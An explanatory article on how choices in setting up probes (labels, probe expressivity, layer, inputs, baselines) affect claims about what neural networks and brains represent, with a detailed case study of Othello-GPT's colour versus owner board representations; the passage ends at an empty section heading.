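# How the Choice of Probe Hypothesis Shapes Claims About What a Neural Network Represents

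## Probes and the choices that make up a probe hypothesis

In machine learning, a probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property of an input from the internal activity of a larger neural network. The property might be the part of speech of a word, the kind of animal in a photograph or the state of a square on a game board. Researchers can read every number inside an artificial network, but the numbers aren't labeled, and probing is one of the most widely used ways to link them to familiar concepts. Neuroscientists do the same with recordings of brain activity and usually call it decoding. In both fields, a probe that predicts well suggests that the network or brain represents the property. How far that inference holds depends on the assumptions the researcher made when setting up the probe, which together make up the probe hypothesis.

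### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear function to the results and passes the new list to the next layer. The weights are set during training and stay the same for every input. The numbers each layer outputs, called activations, change with the input, so a search for information about the input starts with them. A list of 512 activations is also a point in a 512-dimensional space, which is why much of the field's vocabulary is geometric (directions, distances, subspaces).

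Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a separate list of activations for each token position from the bottom of the network to the top. This running list is the residual stream. Each layer contains an attention module, which moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the list at each position separately. Both add their output to the stream instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the mechanisms inside networks, write the update at layer l as follows, leaving out a normalisation step:

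hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁) + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

Here hₗ is the stream after layer l, and h′ₗ is the stream after the attention module adds its output. The stream at any layer therefore equals the token's initial encoding plus the sum of everything that components have added since. At a middle layer, the stream may contain both information that later layers need and leftover information that no later layer uses, and a probe can pick up either.

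### Fitting a probe

Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, define a probe as a supervised model that finds the best mapping between activations and a set of features, within limits on the form of that mapping. "Supervised" means that the researcher supplies the right answers. The researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the activations at one chosen place, labels each record and divides the records into a training set and a test set. Fitting adjusts the probe's weights to match the training labels, while the network's own weights stay fixed. The probe is then judged by its score on the test set because, as Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) explain in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, a decoder can reach high accuracy on its training data even when the responses contain no information about the stimulus.

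The simplest probe in common use is linear:

p = softmax(Wx)

In this formula x is the list of activations and W is a table of weights. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, used it on Othello-GPT, a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello, to work out from 512 activations whether a square was empty, black or white. For one square, W amounts to three sets of 512 weights. Each set yields a weighted sum, which is the score for one of the three answers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each of them and dividing by the total. A two-layer probe inserts a step:

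p = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x))

W₂ forms a set of intermediate sums, ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and W₁ computes the scores from what remains. The ReLU gives the probe its extra power, because without it W₁ and W₂ would multiply into a single matrix and the probe would be linear again. With the ReLU and enough intermediate sums, the probe can approximate almost any function of the activations. This helps researchers find information in whatever form it takes, but makes it harder for them to learn how the network has arranged that information.

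### From brain imaging to neural networks

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity in small blocks of tissue, or voxels. Researchers traditionally analyzed each voxel separately. Cox and Savoy (2003), in *Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) "brain reading"*, trained classifiers on patterns across many voxels and used them to identify which of ten object categories a person was looking at from 20 seconds of data. The classifiers did equally well when the training and test sessions were more than a week apart.

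Kamitani and Tong (2005), in *Decoding the visual and subjective contents of the human brain*, tried to decode a finer feature, the orientation of a striped pattern. Evidence from monkeys suggests that the columns of cells that prefer one orientation are less than half a millimetre wide, while the voxels measured three millimetres on a side. Kamitani and Tong guessed that each voxel would still respond slightly more to some orientations than to others, and that many of these weak preferences combined would reveal the orientation. Their decoder computed a weighted sum of 400 voxels for each of eight orientations and chose the orientation with the largest sum. On held-out trials, its typical error ranged from 18 to 31 degrees across four subjects, compared with about 53 for guessing.

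In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), Alain and Bengio fitted linear classifiers to every layer of image-recognition networks. They called these classifiers "probes" and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. Ivanova and colleagues trace the idea to neuroscience and name Alain and Bengio among several groups that introduced it to artificial networks, while Barez and colleagues credit natural language researchers. Alain and Bengio's review of related work doesn't mention brain imaging, so the technique may well have arisen twice. Even so, *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes linear probing as "essentially equivalent" to the pattern analysis of voxels.

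### Six choices

Setting up a probe requires choosing a target variable and its labels, the mappings the probe may use, the probe's direction, where in the network to read, the inputs, and what to compare the score with. Each choice can change the conclusion about what the network represents, even when the network stays the same.

Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, illustrate the choice of target variable with apples. An experimenter looks for brain activity that represents ripeness, using a variety in which the red apples tend to be ripe and the green ones do not. Activity that tracks colour will then predict ripeness, and the experimenter will mistake it for activity that represents ripeness unless the study also includes apples that are green when ripe. Even the right variable can be labelled in more than one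 way. For example, a disc on a game board can be labelled as black or white, or as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

Kamitani and Tong's control analysis shows that a probe's success depends on which mappings it is allowed to use. They gave their linear decoder the pixels of the striped images, with the position of the stripes shifted at random. The decoder did poorly even though people can see the orientation, because no weighted sum of pixel intensities expresses it. Once the images had passed through nonlinear orientation filters, the same kind of linear decoder could tell perpendicular stripes apart almost perfectly.

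A probe's direction is whether it predicts the variable from the activations or, as an encoding probe does, the activations from the variable. The two directions can give different results. Ivanova and colleagues point out that a phonetic and a syntactic description of a sentence might be equally decodable from a layer while one accounts for far more of the layer's activity.

A claim that a network "linearly encodes" an image's category needs to specify the layer, because a probe's error can depend on where it reads from the network. In Alain and Bengio's experiments on ResNet-50, an image classifier, a linear probe for the category was wrong 99% of the time on the raw input, 77% of the time about halfway up the network, and 31% of the time at the last block they tested.

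The choice of inputs determines how far a result generalises. Suppose a decoder learns to distinguish one picture of a cat from one picture of a dog, and then succeeds on fresh recordings of responses to the same two pictures. Kriegeskorte and Douglas observe that a decoder would also succeed with recordings from the retina, since any two different images produce different patterns there. Testing whether the activity separates the two categories requires pictures of new cats and dogs.

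The remaining choice is the comparison. Alain and Bengio also probed a small handwritten-digit network before training it. Its random layers alone reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Without this comparison, a reader could mistake the 2% error for a result of training.

### Four claims and the word "representation"

Researchers use probe results to support claims that information about the target variable is present in the activations, that it has a certain format, that it is absent, or that the network uses it.

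Presence is the easiest claim to establish, because a score on test data that clearly beats a suitable baseline is enough. Barez and colleagues list testing for presence among the proper uses of probing. It is also a modest claim, because if each layer depends on the input only through the layer before it, processing can lose information about the input but cannot add any. Whatever one probe can read from a late layer, another could in principle read from an earlier one. Neuroscientists call this the problem of "decoding from the retina", since an object's identity may be decodable from the retina even though the retina does not recognise objects.

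Deeper layers change the format of information. Alain and Bengio show a photograph of a lion beside the same image file printed as hexadecimal digits. The digits contain at least as much information as the photograph, but a person in danger could act only on the photograph. A claim about format should therefore specify who or what is reading the information. Kriegeskorte and Douglas call information "explicit" when a single downstream neuron could extract it, and they treat a linear decoder's success as a sign that one could.

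Showing that information is absent is harder, because a low score may also mean that the probe was too simple to extract it. Kamitani and Tong's decoder performed at chance in MT+, a brain area that responds to motion, and they concluded that this area showed no evidence of orientation selectivity. This wording is careful, since a linear decoder on three-millimetre voxels could have missed a code that was nonlinear or too fine-grained.

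Whether a network uses the information a probe reads depends on what happens after the point of reading, so no probe score at that point can settle the question. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) warns against confusing decodability with mechanism. It uses interventions, which are deliberate changes to the activations during a run, to test whether the output depends on those activations.

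Using the word "representation" tends to blur the differences between these claims. Kriegeskorte and Douglas adopt a definition in which a pattern of activity represents information about the world if its function is to convey that information to later regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour. A decoding result alone doesn't establish this, because it doesn't show that later regions use the information. Not everyone uses this definition. *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion* found that neuroscience authors generally agreed that the field lacked a theory of representation, and that they shared little beyond the idea that something neural is related to something in the environment.

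Pohl and colleagues try to bring order by separating four properties. Let s be the feature and r the neural response. The entropy H measures how much a quantity varies, and the mutual information I(s; r) measures how much knowing one of the two reduces uncertainty about the other. Then

sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

specificity = I(s; r) / H(r)

A feature with two equally likely values has one bit of entropy. If a response with twenty bits of entropy fully determines that feature, sensitivity is 1 and specificity is 0.05, so the feature is perfectly decodable but accounts for only a twentieth of the response's entropy. Decoding scores approximate sensitivity, and encoding scores approximate specificity. Invariance means that the response stays the same when other features change and the feature of interest does not. The remaining property, functionality, means that the response is used downstream.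 Sensitivity and specificity don't depend on the response's format, because scrambling the response with any reversible function leaves the mutual information unchanged. A researcher therefore has to restrict the probe to draw any conclusion about format.

### Letting the research goal choose the probe

Language model researchers debated for several years how simple a probe should be. Ivanova and colleagues argue that there is no general answer, because studies with different goals need different probes. They describe five goals, each with different implications for the probe's direction and expressivity (the range of mappings it allows).

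| Goal | Direction | Allowed mappings |
|---|---|---|
| Find out whether a feature is predictable at all | Decoding | No limit |
| Find out which of several feature sets fits the activations best | Usually encoding | No limit required, but the sets must be of comparable complexity |
| Guide a causal intervention | Either | No limit |
| Find out whether later stages could easily use a feature | Decoding | Only what a later stage could compute |
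| Discover structure in the activations | Either | The form of the mapping is the hypothesis, and simple forms say most |

The row on usability is the most contestable. Many neuroscientists use only linear decoders, arguing that a downstream neuron takes weighted sums of its inputs. Ivanova and colleagues reply that much of the computation in a neuron's dendrites is nonlinear, as are the vast majority of the steps between layers in language models. A linear probe may therefore underestimate what the next layer can extract. They want researchers to justify the restriction case by case, or to measure how complex a mapping the feature requires instead of giving it a pass or fail.

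Ivanova and colleagues note that nobody had shown systematically that simple probes are better at finding the features a network uses. They are also cautious about interventions, because deleting information about parts of speech from an early layer will damage performance even if the network doesn't use that information until several layers later.

The argument is persuasive. It means that if a published study used a powerful probe to test whether a feature was predictable, its results cannot show how the network organises that feature, however well the probe scored.

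### Reading brains and reading networks

According to de-Wit and colleagues (2016), in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, a single three-millimetre voxel in the primary visual cortex contains about 40,000 neurons. An fMRI decoder therefore works from averages over many neurons. In an artificial network, researchers can read every unit at once and exactly, under any condition they choose. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, notes that this is more access than experimenters have to even the simplest organisms, and so proposes testing neuroscience's methods on artificial networks.

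Inputs are just as plentiful. Kamitani and Tong had 20 to 24 trials per orientation from each subject, whereas Li and colleagues used a program to generate 20 million training games. The first advantage of studying artificial networks that Chris Olah lists in his essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) is that researchers can get every neuron's response to as many stimuli as they want.

Interventions on brains and on artificial neural networks differ more in precision than in kind. Neuroscientists can use optogenetics to switch genetically targeted neurons on or off with light, and have implanted false memories by manipulating particular groups of cells. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) compares this with activation patching, in which a researcher replaces the activations at an exact location in a network and observes the output.

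Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that when a decoder of brain activity does better than chance but far from perfectly, it is hard to tell whether the errors come from the neural code or from noisy, incomplete measurement. A probe on an artificial network reads the activations exactly, so its errors have to come from the labels, the form of the probe, the data used to fit it, or the network.

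## Othello-GPT: the same activations read with two sets of labels

Changing only the labels reversed a published conclusion about Othello-GPT, a small transformer. In 2022, researchers concluded that it represented the state of the board nonlinearly. In 2023, others redefined two of the three labels and read the board from the same network almost perfectly with a linear probe.

### The game and the network

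In Othello, two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour. Every trapped disc then changes colour. A player with no legal move passes. One move can change discs on the far side of the board, so working out the position from a list of moves takes a fair amount of computation.

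Li and colleagues trained the network on lists of moves from games of random legal play. It never received the board, the disc colours or the rules. Its vocabulary was the 60 squares where a player can place a disc, and its task was to predict the next move. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. To check whether the network had memorised games, they picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy's error rate was still 0.02% on games it had never seen. Memorised sequences could not explain this, so Li and colleagues looked for a representation of the board.

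### Labelling discs by colour

For each layer, Li and colleagues trained linear and two-layer probes to classify every square as black, white or empty. The linear probes had error rates between 20.4% and 23.1%, not far below the 26.7% to 28.9% for linear probes on a randomly initialised network. The two-layer probes had an error rate of 11.3% after the first layer and 1.7% after the seventh, while on the random network their error rate stayed at about 26%.

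The random network helps test whether the two-layer probe is powerful enough to work out the board by itself from traces of the moves in the activations. The random network preserves such traces too, but the extra layer hardly helped there. Training must therefore have put something into the activations that the two-layer probe could use and the linear probe could not. Li and colleagues concluded that the board representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

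Othello-GPT looked like a counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis, which many interpretability researchers assume. It holds that networks represent features as directions in activation space, so that a weighted sum is enough to read each one. Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* reports that Chris Olah predicted the two-layer probe was doing a computation on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the original paper, expected the representation itself to be nonlinear.

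### Labelling discs by owner

Nanda found that one neuron in layer 5 responded to white on D1 and black on E2 when the move number was odd, and to the reverse when it was even. Black normally plays the odd moves, so in both cases the opponent held D1 and the player about to move held E2. This suggested labelling each disc as that player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) tested the idea on the network that Li and colleagues had released. They trained linear probes to classify each square as mine, yours or empty, where "mine" means the disc belongs to the player about to move. On 1,000 held-out games, the probes correctly classified the following percentages of squares at each of eight depths in the network.

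| Depth | Random network, linear probe | Colour labels, linear probe | Colour labels, two-layer probe | Owner labels, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.0 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 35.1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| 2 | 33.9 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| 3 | 35.5 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| 4 | 34.8 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| 5 | 34.7 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| 6 | 34.4 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| 7 | 34.5 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

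Always choosing the most frequent label for a given square at a given move number scores 61.8%. The linear colour probe never gets much above 75%, while the linear owner probe reaches 99.6%, slightly more than the best two-layer colour probe.

The table's owner column probably starts one layer later than its colour columns. Before the first layer, the residual stream at the latest move holds only that move and its place in the sequence, which isn't enough to get 90.9% of the board right. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) reports 90.8% after the first layer and 94.8% after the second. The offset makes little difference to the comparison, because the linear colour probe stays near 75% from the first layer onwards.

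The random-network scores are also surprisingly low. A score of 35% is close to guessing at random among three answers, and worse than always answering "empty". Li and colleagues got 71% to 73% from linear probes on a random network, which is more plausible for a properly fitted probe. Against that baseline, training the network raised the linear colour probe's score by only a few points.

Other studies have reproduced the main result. Hazineh and colleagues trained their own eight-layer network and got probe accuracies of 74.9% to 75.8% with colour labels and up to 99.5% with owner labels. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested the original network and measured 74.5% for a linear colour probe and 98.6% for a linear owner probe. A nonlinear probe with owner labels did no better, at 98.5%.

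### Why a weighted sum cannot recover colour

A short calculation explains the failure. For an occupied square, let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. If c is +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, then

c = m × t

Suppose the activations contain m and t as separate directions. A linear probe for colour then needs weights a and b and a constant k such that, for all four combinations of m and t, am + bt + k is positive for black discs and negative for white ones.

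| Owner | To move | m | t | c | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player about to move | Black | +1 | +1 | +1 | a + b + k > 0 |
| Player about to move | White | +1 | −1 | −1 | a − b + k < 0 |
| Opponent | Black | −1 | +1 | −1 | −a + b + k < 0 |
| Opponent | White | −1 | −1 | +1 | −a − b + k > 0 |

Adding the two requirements for black discs gives 2k > 0, and adding the two for white discs gives 2k < 0. These can't both be true, so no choice of weights works. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) problem, the standard example of a function that a linear classifier cannot compute.

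A two-layer probe has no such difficulty, because

c = ReLU(m + t) + ReLU(−m − t) − 1

gives the right answer in all four cases. Nanda suspected that the original two-layer probes had learned something of this kind, combining "I am playing white" with "this square has my colour".

Nanda tested this explanation by training a linear colour probe only on positions with black to move. In those positions t is constant and colour coincides with ownership, so the probe should work if the explanation is right. Its accuracy was near-perfect. The same probe also worked fairly well on positions with white to move once its black and white outputs were swapped, though it was less accurate in the corners.

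The calculation also gives a rough idea of the score that a linear colour probe should get on all positions together. A linear rule could in principle get three of the four cases right, for instance by answering "black" only when m and t are both +1. But researchers train these probes to assign high probability to the right answer, and confident mistakes are costly. If the four cases are equally common, colour is uncorrelated with m and with t, and the best fit sets a, b and k to zero. The probe then gives each colour a probability of one half, which amounts to a coin flip. Li and colleagues report that always answering "empty" would be right 52.95% of the time. A probe that identifies every empty square and guesses the colour of every disc should therefore score

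0.5295 + 0.4705 / 2 ≈ 0.765

or about 76.5%, close to the observed 75%.

This estimate relies on several simplifying assumptions. The probe is unlikely to read empty squares perfectly, although Nanda and colleagues measured 98.9% accuracy for empty against occupied after the first layer's attention heads. The four cases aren't equally common either, since the player about to move tends to own fewer than half of the discs because the opponent has just added one and flipped others. The activations may also contain information about colour besides m and t. Finally, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) point out in *From States to Dynamics* that passes aren't recorded in the list of moves, so the same player sometimes moves twice in a row and the move number no longer reliably shows whose turn it is.

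The 52.95% figure is also open to doubt. The board holds about 34 discs on average over a 60-move game, so roughly 53% of squares are occupied and 47% are empty. The published figure may be the share of occupied squares, in which case the estimate drops to about 73.5%. In Garg's sample, a constant answer is right 46% of the time, which gives an estimate of 73%, against a measured 74.5%. All of these are near 75%. The linear probes of Li and colleagues scored somewhat higher, at 76.9% to 79.6%, so they probably used some of the extra hints.

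Garg adds a more demanding baseline. A decoder received the move number and, for each square, whether anyone had played there, who and how long ago, but not which discs had since flipped. It reached 80% accuracy on colour and 81% on ownership. The linear colour probe reached only 75%, which is therefore no evidence that the network keeps track of flips. The linear owner probe, however, closed about 92% of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score.

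### Editing the board

High accuracy with owner labels doesn't show that the network uses ownership to choose moves. Li and colleagues had already used their two-layer colour probes to test whether the board information affects the output. They picked one square, adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe's prediction for that square changed, and let the network finish its computation. They then compared the network's top N predictions with the N legal moves on the edited board, counting both the illegal moves predicted and the legal moves missed. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 over 1,000 positions, and from 2.59 to 0.06 over another 1,000 that no legal game can reach.

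Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradient descent with a single addition:

x′ = x + αd

Here x is the list of activations, d is the linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on the chosen square, and α sets the strength of the edit. They made this edit at every layer and scored it the same way.

| Edit | No intervention | Two-layer probe | Linear addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's owner | 2.723 errors | 0.12 | 0.10 |
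| Remove a disc | 2.73 errors | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The equation c = m × t suggests why edits based on the colour probes worked so well even if the network represents ownership. At any one position t is fixed, so making a disc look black instead of white means reversing m. Gradient descent on the colour probe could therefore have found the ownership direction without anyone having named it. If so, the success of the original edits was good evidence that board information affects the moves, but gave no evidence about whether the code was linear.

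The relabelling changed which variable researchers took the network to represent. It also refuted one inference drawn from the failure of linear colour probes, that the network encodes the board nonlinearly. The claims that the activations contain the board and that the network's predictions depend on it both survived, and the simpler edit strengthened them. The original measurements also stand, because a linear probe cannot read colour from these activations.

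In hindsight, ownership suits the task better. The network predicts moves for both players with the same weights, and the rule for a legal move is the same for both once the discs are labelled "mine" and "yours". Nanda and colleagues present their result as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions", and they don't think there is always a fact about which variable is the natural one. They imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron encodes distance nonlinearly, but it linearly encodes squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law.

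The effect of an edit also depends on the layer. Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time and found that edits mostly worked in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits to the last two layers had almost no effect, even though linear probes were near their peak accuracy there. In a one-layer network, linear probes could read the board and about 95% of the predicted moves were legal, but editing the board representation did not change the predictions in the expected way. A linear board representation can evidently form without the network relying on it.

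### Flipped discs and late-game moves

The owner labels made it easier to study how the network computes the board. Nanda and colleagues found that some attention heads attend only to the current player's past moves and others only to the opponent's, so each head switches between even and odd positions as the turn changes. This switching would be unnecessary if the network tracked black and white.

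They also found an unexpected variable, whether the latest move had flipped a given disc. A linear probe identified the flipped discs with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) that rose from 75 at the first depth to 97 in the later layers. When they subtracted the "flipped" direction for one of those discs, the network's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal if the disc had not flipped. The average number of errors, measured against that alternative board, fell from 1.686 to 0.486.

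A person would use flips to update the board after each move. The transformer can't update the board one move at a time, because it has only eight layers and a game has up to 60 moves, so it has to work out the board at every position in the move sequence in parallel. The flipped variable is therefore a clue to an algorithm that the board probes alone do not reveal.

For each position, Nanda and colleagues recorded the earliest layer at which the probes got all 64 squares right and the earliest layer at which the network's top predictions were all legal. From about move 30, the legal moves often came first, and this became more common as the game went on. The pattern persisted when they required only 90% of the board to be correct, or only the squares that make each move legal. These late-game results conflict with the usual account of the network, which *Automatically Finding Rule-Based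 Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises as updating its board and then using the board to predict legal moves.

By that stage few squares are empty and more of them are legal moves, so a simpler rule that needs less of the board may be enough. But late-game edits still reduced the average number of errors from 1.988 to 0.112, so the network was still using the board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several circuits for finding legal moves, or that it makes an early guess with little computation and later refines it using the board. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. The linear probe correctly describes a variable that the network uses, but that variable is only part of how the network plays.

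### Shared structure among the directions

The linear owner probe consists of 192 separate directions, one for each of three states on each of 64 squares. Its structure doesn't reflect that D4 is next to D5, or that "mine" means the same thing on both squares. A better description might include these relations.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, tested this with a probe that learns one vector for each square and one for each state. It computes the score for square s being in state c as

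score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f_c

where rₛ is the square's vector, f_c is the state's vector, and B is a matrix that the probe obtains from the activations by a linear map. The idea comes from tensor product representations, an older scheme for combining "roles" (here squares) with "fillers" (here their contents) in a single list of numbers.

The tensor-product probe, with 52 numbers for each square and two for each state, reached 99% accuracy using 57.5% as many parameters as the separate linear probes. Cao and colleagues trained both kinds of probe on the same data and got 99.20% for the tensor-product probe and 99.37% for the ordinary one, so the extra constraint lowered accuracy by only 0.17 percentage points.

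This is consistent with the linear result. The tensor-product probe is also a linear probe, since its score for any given square and state is a weighted sum of the activations, but it requires all 192 directions to be built from shared parts. Its success therefore supports the more specific claim that the board can be read linearly using such directions.

Lee and colleagues compared their tensor-product probe with a standard low-rank approximation of the linear probes' weights, and the results suggest that not every method of compressing the directions would have done as well. With the same number of parameters, the approximation reached only 85% accuracy, and it needed about 50% more parameters to reach 99%. The comparison somewhat favours the tensor-product probe, because that probe was fitted directly to the board, while the approximation was only meant to stay close to existing weights.

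The geometry of the square vectors is more informative. The probe had no information about which squares were adjacent, but about 60% of each square's nearest neighbours among the vectors were also its neighbours on the board. Row and column distances explained 54% of the variation in similarity between pairs of square vectors. They explained only 24% when Lee and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on random codes for the same boards, so some of the geometry comes from the game positions and the form of the probe. The rest seems to come from Othello-GPT's activations.

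Edits based on the shared vectors also reduced the number of move errors to nearly zero, but Lee and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the network itself represents the board this way. Like ordinary linear edits, these edits add a direction to the activations, so they cannot show that the network handles squares and states as separate parts. The factors also aren't unique, because changing the linear map can cancel a change to the square or state vectors and leave every score the same.

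Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, make the same point about linear probes in general. They approximated several networks' activations on digit sequences and simple sentences as combinations of roles and fillers, then used these approximations to construct linear probes. These probes performed comparably to ones trained in the usual way. Linear probes will succeed if activations have a role-and-filler structure, so their success doesn't rule out that structure.

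Cao and colleagues extended probing from the state of the board to the rules of the game. They used pairs of games that were identical up to a certain move, which was legal in one game and illegal in the other. A linear probe on the layer-5 activations distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy. Its AUROC was 0.94, meaning it had a 94% chance of rating a random illegal move as more likely to be illegal than a random legal one. Another linear probe, with 78% accuracy, sorted moves into legal ones and three kinds of violation: playing on an occupied square, failing to trap a disc, and making a move that only the opponent could legally make.

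The second probe was weakest on moves to occupied squares, which is surprising because a linear probe can easily tell empty squares from occupied ones. It probably did poorly because it used the activations at the position of the suspect move itself, by which point the network has registered a disc on that square whether or not the move was legal. Identifying the violation requires information about whether the square was empty one move earlier, which a representation of the current board doesn't directly supply.

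Cao and colleagues also tried to detect violations without labels, by measuring how far the activations moved from one turn to the next. This did better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.68, but the distances for legal and illegal moves overlapped heavily. Cao and colleagues leave causal tests for future work, so it is not yet known whether the network uses a separate representation of legality or the probes detect a by-product of its predictions about the board and the next move.

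## What a successful probe shows

A linear probe can read the owner of almost every disc from Othello-GPT's activations. Concluding that the network represents ownership takes a further inference. Neuroscientists have long made the same kind of inference from brain recordings. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) call the principle behind it the decoder's dictum and argue that it is false. According to the dictum, being able to decode information from patterns of neural activity is strong evidence about what the patterns represent.

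### The decoder's dictum

Ritchie and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning behind the dictum roughly as follows.

1. Successful decoding shows that the activity carries information about what the subject was seeing or doing.
2. If a population of neurons encodes something for use elsewhere in the brain, there must be some way to decode it.
3. A representation is a state that carries information in a format the system can use.
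4. Linear classifiers are similar enough to the brain's own way of decoding that the brain can use whatever they can read.
5. So if a linear classifier can decode something from the activity, the activity probably represents it.

Held-out test data can establish the first step. The second says that represented information can be decoded, which does not by itself imply that decodable information is represented. The third is a fairly undemanding definition, so the argument depends mostly on the fourth. Neuroscientists would reject a version of the dictum that covered powerful nonlinear classifiers, and Kamitani and Tong warned early on that such methods might reflect the tuning of the algorithm instead of the tuning of the neurons.

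Language model research has relied on similar reasoning. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes a strong form of the assumption, in which a model represents a property if and only if probes can consistently predict it. In one influential argument, researchers compared probe accuracies across the layers of BERT, a transformer released in 2018, and concluded that it processes surface features first, then syntax, then meaning.

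Ritchie and colleagues object that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy": a classifier will use any weighted sum that separates the conditions, whether or not the brain uses that sum. Their main example is the primary visual cortex (V1). Neuroscientists know a good deal about how cells in V1 encode orientation, but they still disagree about why decoders can read orientation from fMRI data. The decoders may rely on slight imbalances in the cells that each voxel samples, as Kamitani and Tong supposed, or on a large-scale bias in how V1 maps the visual field, or on responses to the edges of the stimulus.

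Motion poses a bigger problem for the dictum. Most cells in the motion area MT+ encode the direction of movement, while fewer than half of V1 neurons are sensitive to motion. Yet one fMRI study that Ritchie and colleagues cite decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and 65% from MT+. Ranking the two areas by decoding accuracy would therefore wrongly identify V1 as the one specialized for motion.

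Some of these problems are specific to brain imaging, since a probe on an artificial network reads individual units rather than blocks of tissue. The fourth step is also more plausible for a transformer, because its next layer begins by taking weighted sums of the residual stream. But the weights in those sums are fixed, and they may ignore the direction the probe found. A linear probe therefore shows at most what the next layer could read with suitable weights. This may explain the one-layer Othello network, where a probe could read the board but the network's moves did not change to match edits to it.

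### Behaviour, receivers and mistakes

One remedy is to check whether the decoded information predicts behaviour. Williams and colleagues had people classify shapes in a brain scanner. They could decode the shape's category from early visual areas and from the lateral occipital cortex, a later area involved in recognising objects. But only decoding from the later area depended on whether the person answered correctly, which suggests that the answers drew on activity there.

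Ritchie and colleagues consider this evidence useful but insufficient. A region can carry information that correlates with what the brain uses, but in a format that later regions must transform before using it. For instance, activity in V1 predicts whether people perceive a certain visual illusion, but this may only mean that early processing influences the later processing that determines what they report.

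Ritchie and colleagues propose testing the format directly, with a psychological model of how people use it. Many such models treat stimuli as points in a space and derive choices and reaction times from the distances between them. If patterns of brain activity form the same kind of space, distances between the patterns should predict behaviour too. Carlson and Ritchie found evidence of this in two studies of object recognition. The farther a pattern lay from a linear classifier's decision boundary, the faster people categorised the object. This is a stricter test than accuracy because it depends on how the patterns are arranged, not just on whether they differ. But it is still a correlation, and a region people don't use could pass it if its activity resembled that of the region they do use. Ritchie and colleagues say the existing results aren't enough to draw conclusions about representation.

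*Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, by De-Wit and colleagues, argues that the information a signal carries depends on how a receiver responds to it. In a thermostat, the current in the wire carries information because a heater responds to it. A heater that runs while the current flows would get a different message from the same wire than a heater that switches state at every pulse, so measuring the current doesn't reveal the message. Likewise, decoding shows that brain activity is informative to the experimenter, but not whether it informs the rest of the brain. An fMRI decoder may combine voxels from the whole of V1, while the next visual area, V2, samples only a small region of V1 at a time. The paper also describes a patient with brain damage whose V1 still contains an orderly map of the visual field. An observer could use this map to tell where objects are relative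 to one another, but the patient is severely impaired at judging this.

Pohl and colleagues include the same requirement in the property they call functionality, and they insist that it is causal, because a statistical dependence between activity and behaviour can always come from unrecorded activity that drives both. As an example of better evidence, they cite an experiment in which Salzman and colleagues electrically stimulated neurons in the motion area of monkeys' brains. This shifted the monkeys' reports of which way a visual stimulus moved towards the direction to which those neurons respond most strongly.

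Another proposed requirement is that a representation can be wrong. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes this as one of Harding's (2023) three criteria for representation in language models. The reasoning is that if representing something correctly explains why a system succeeds, representing it incorrectly should explain why it fails. The 2025 paper argues that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own, so misrepresentation shouldn't be a criterion for whether a state is a representation.

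Even if that is right as philosophy, the criterion suggests a good experiment. A researcher can collect the inputs on which a probe reads the wrong value and check whether the network's output is wrong in the same way. Williams and colleagues found that when a participant misjudged a shape, the decoder for the later visual area often made the same mistake. Training a probe on true labels tends to hide such cases, because it treats every prediction that differs from the true label as the probe's error.

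### Decoding from the retina

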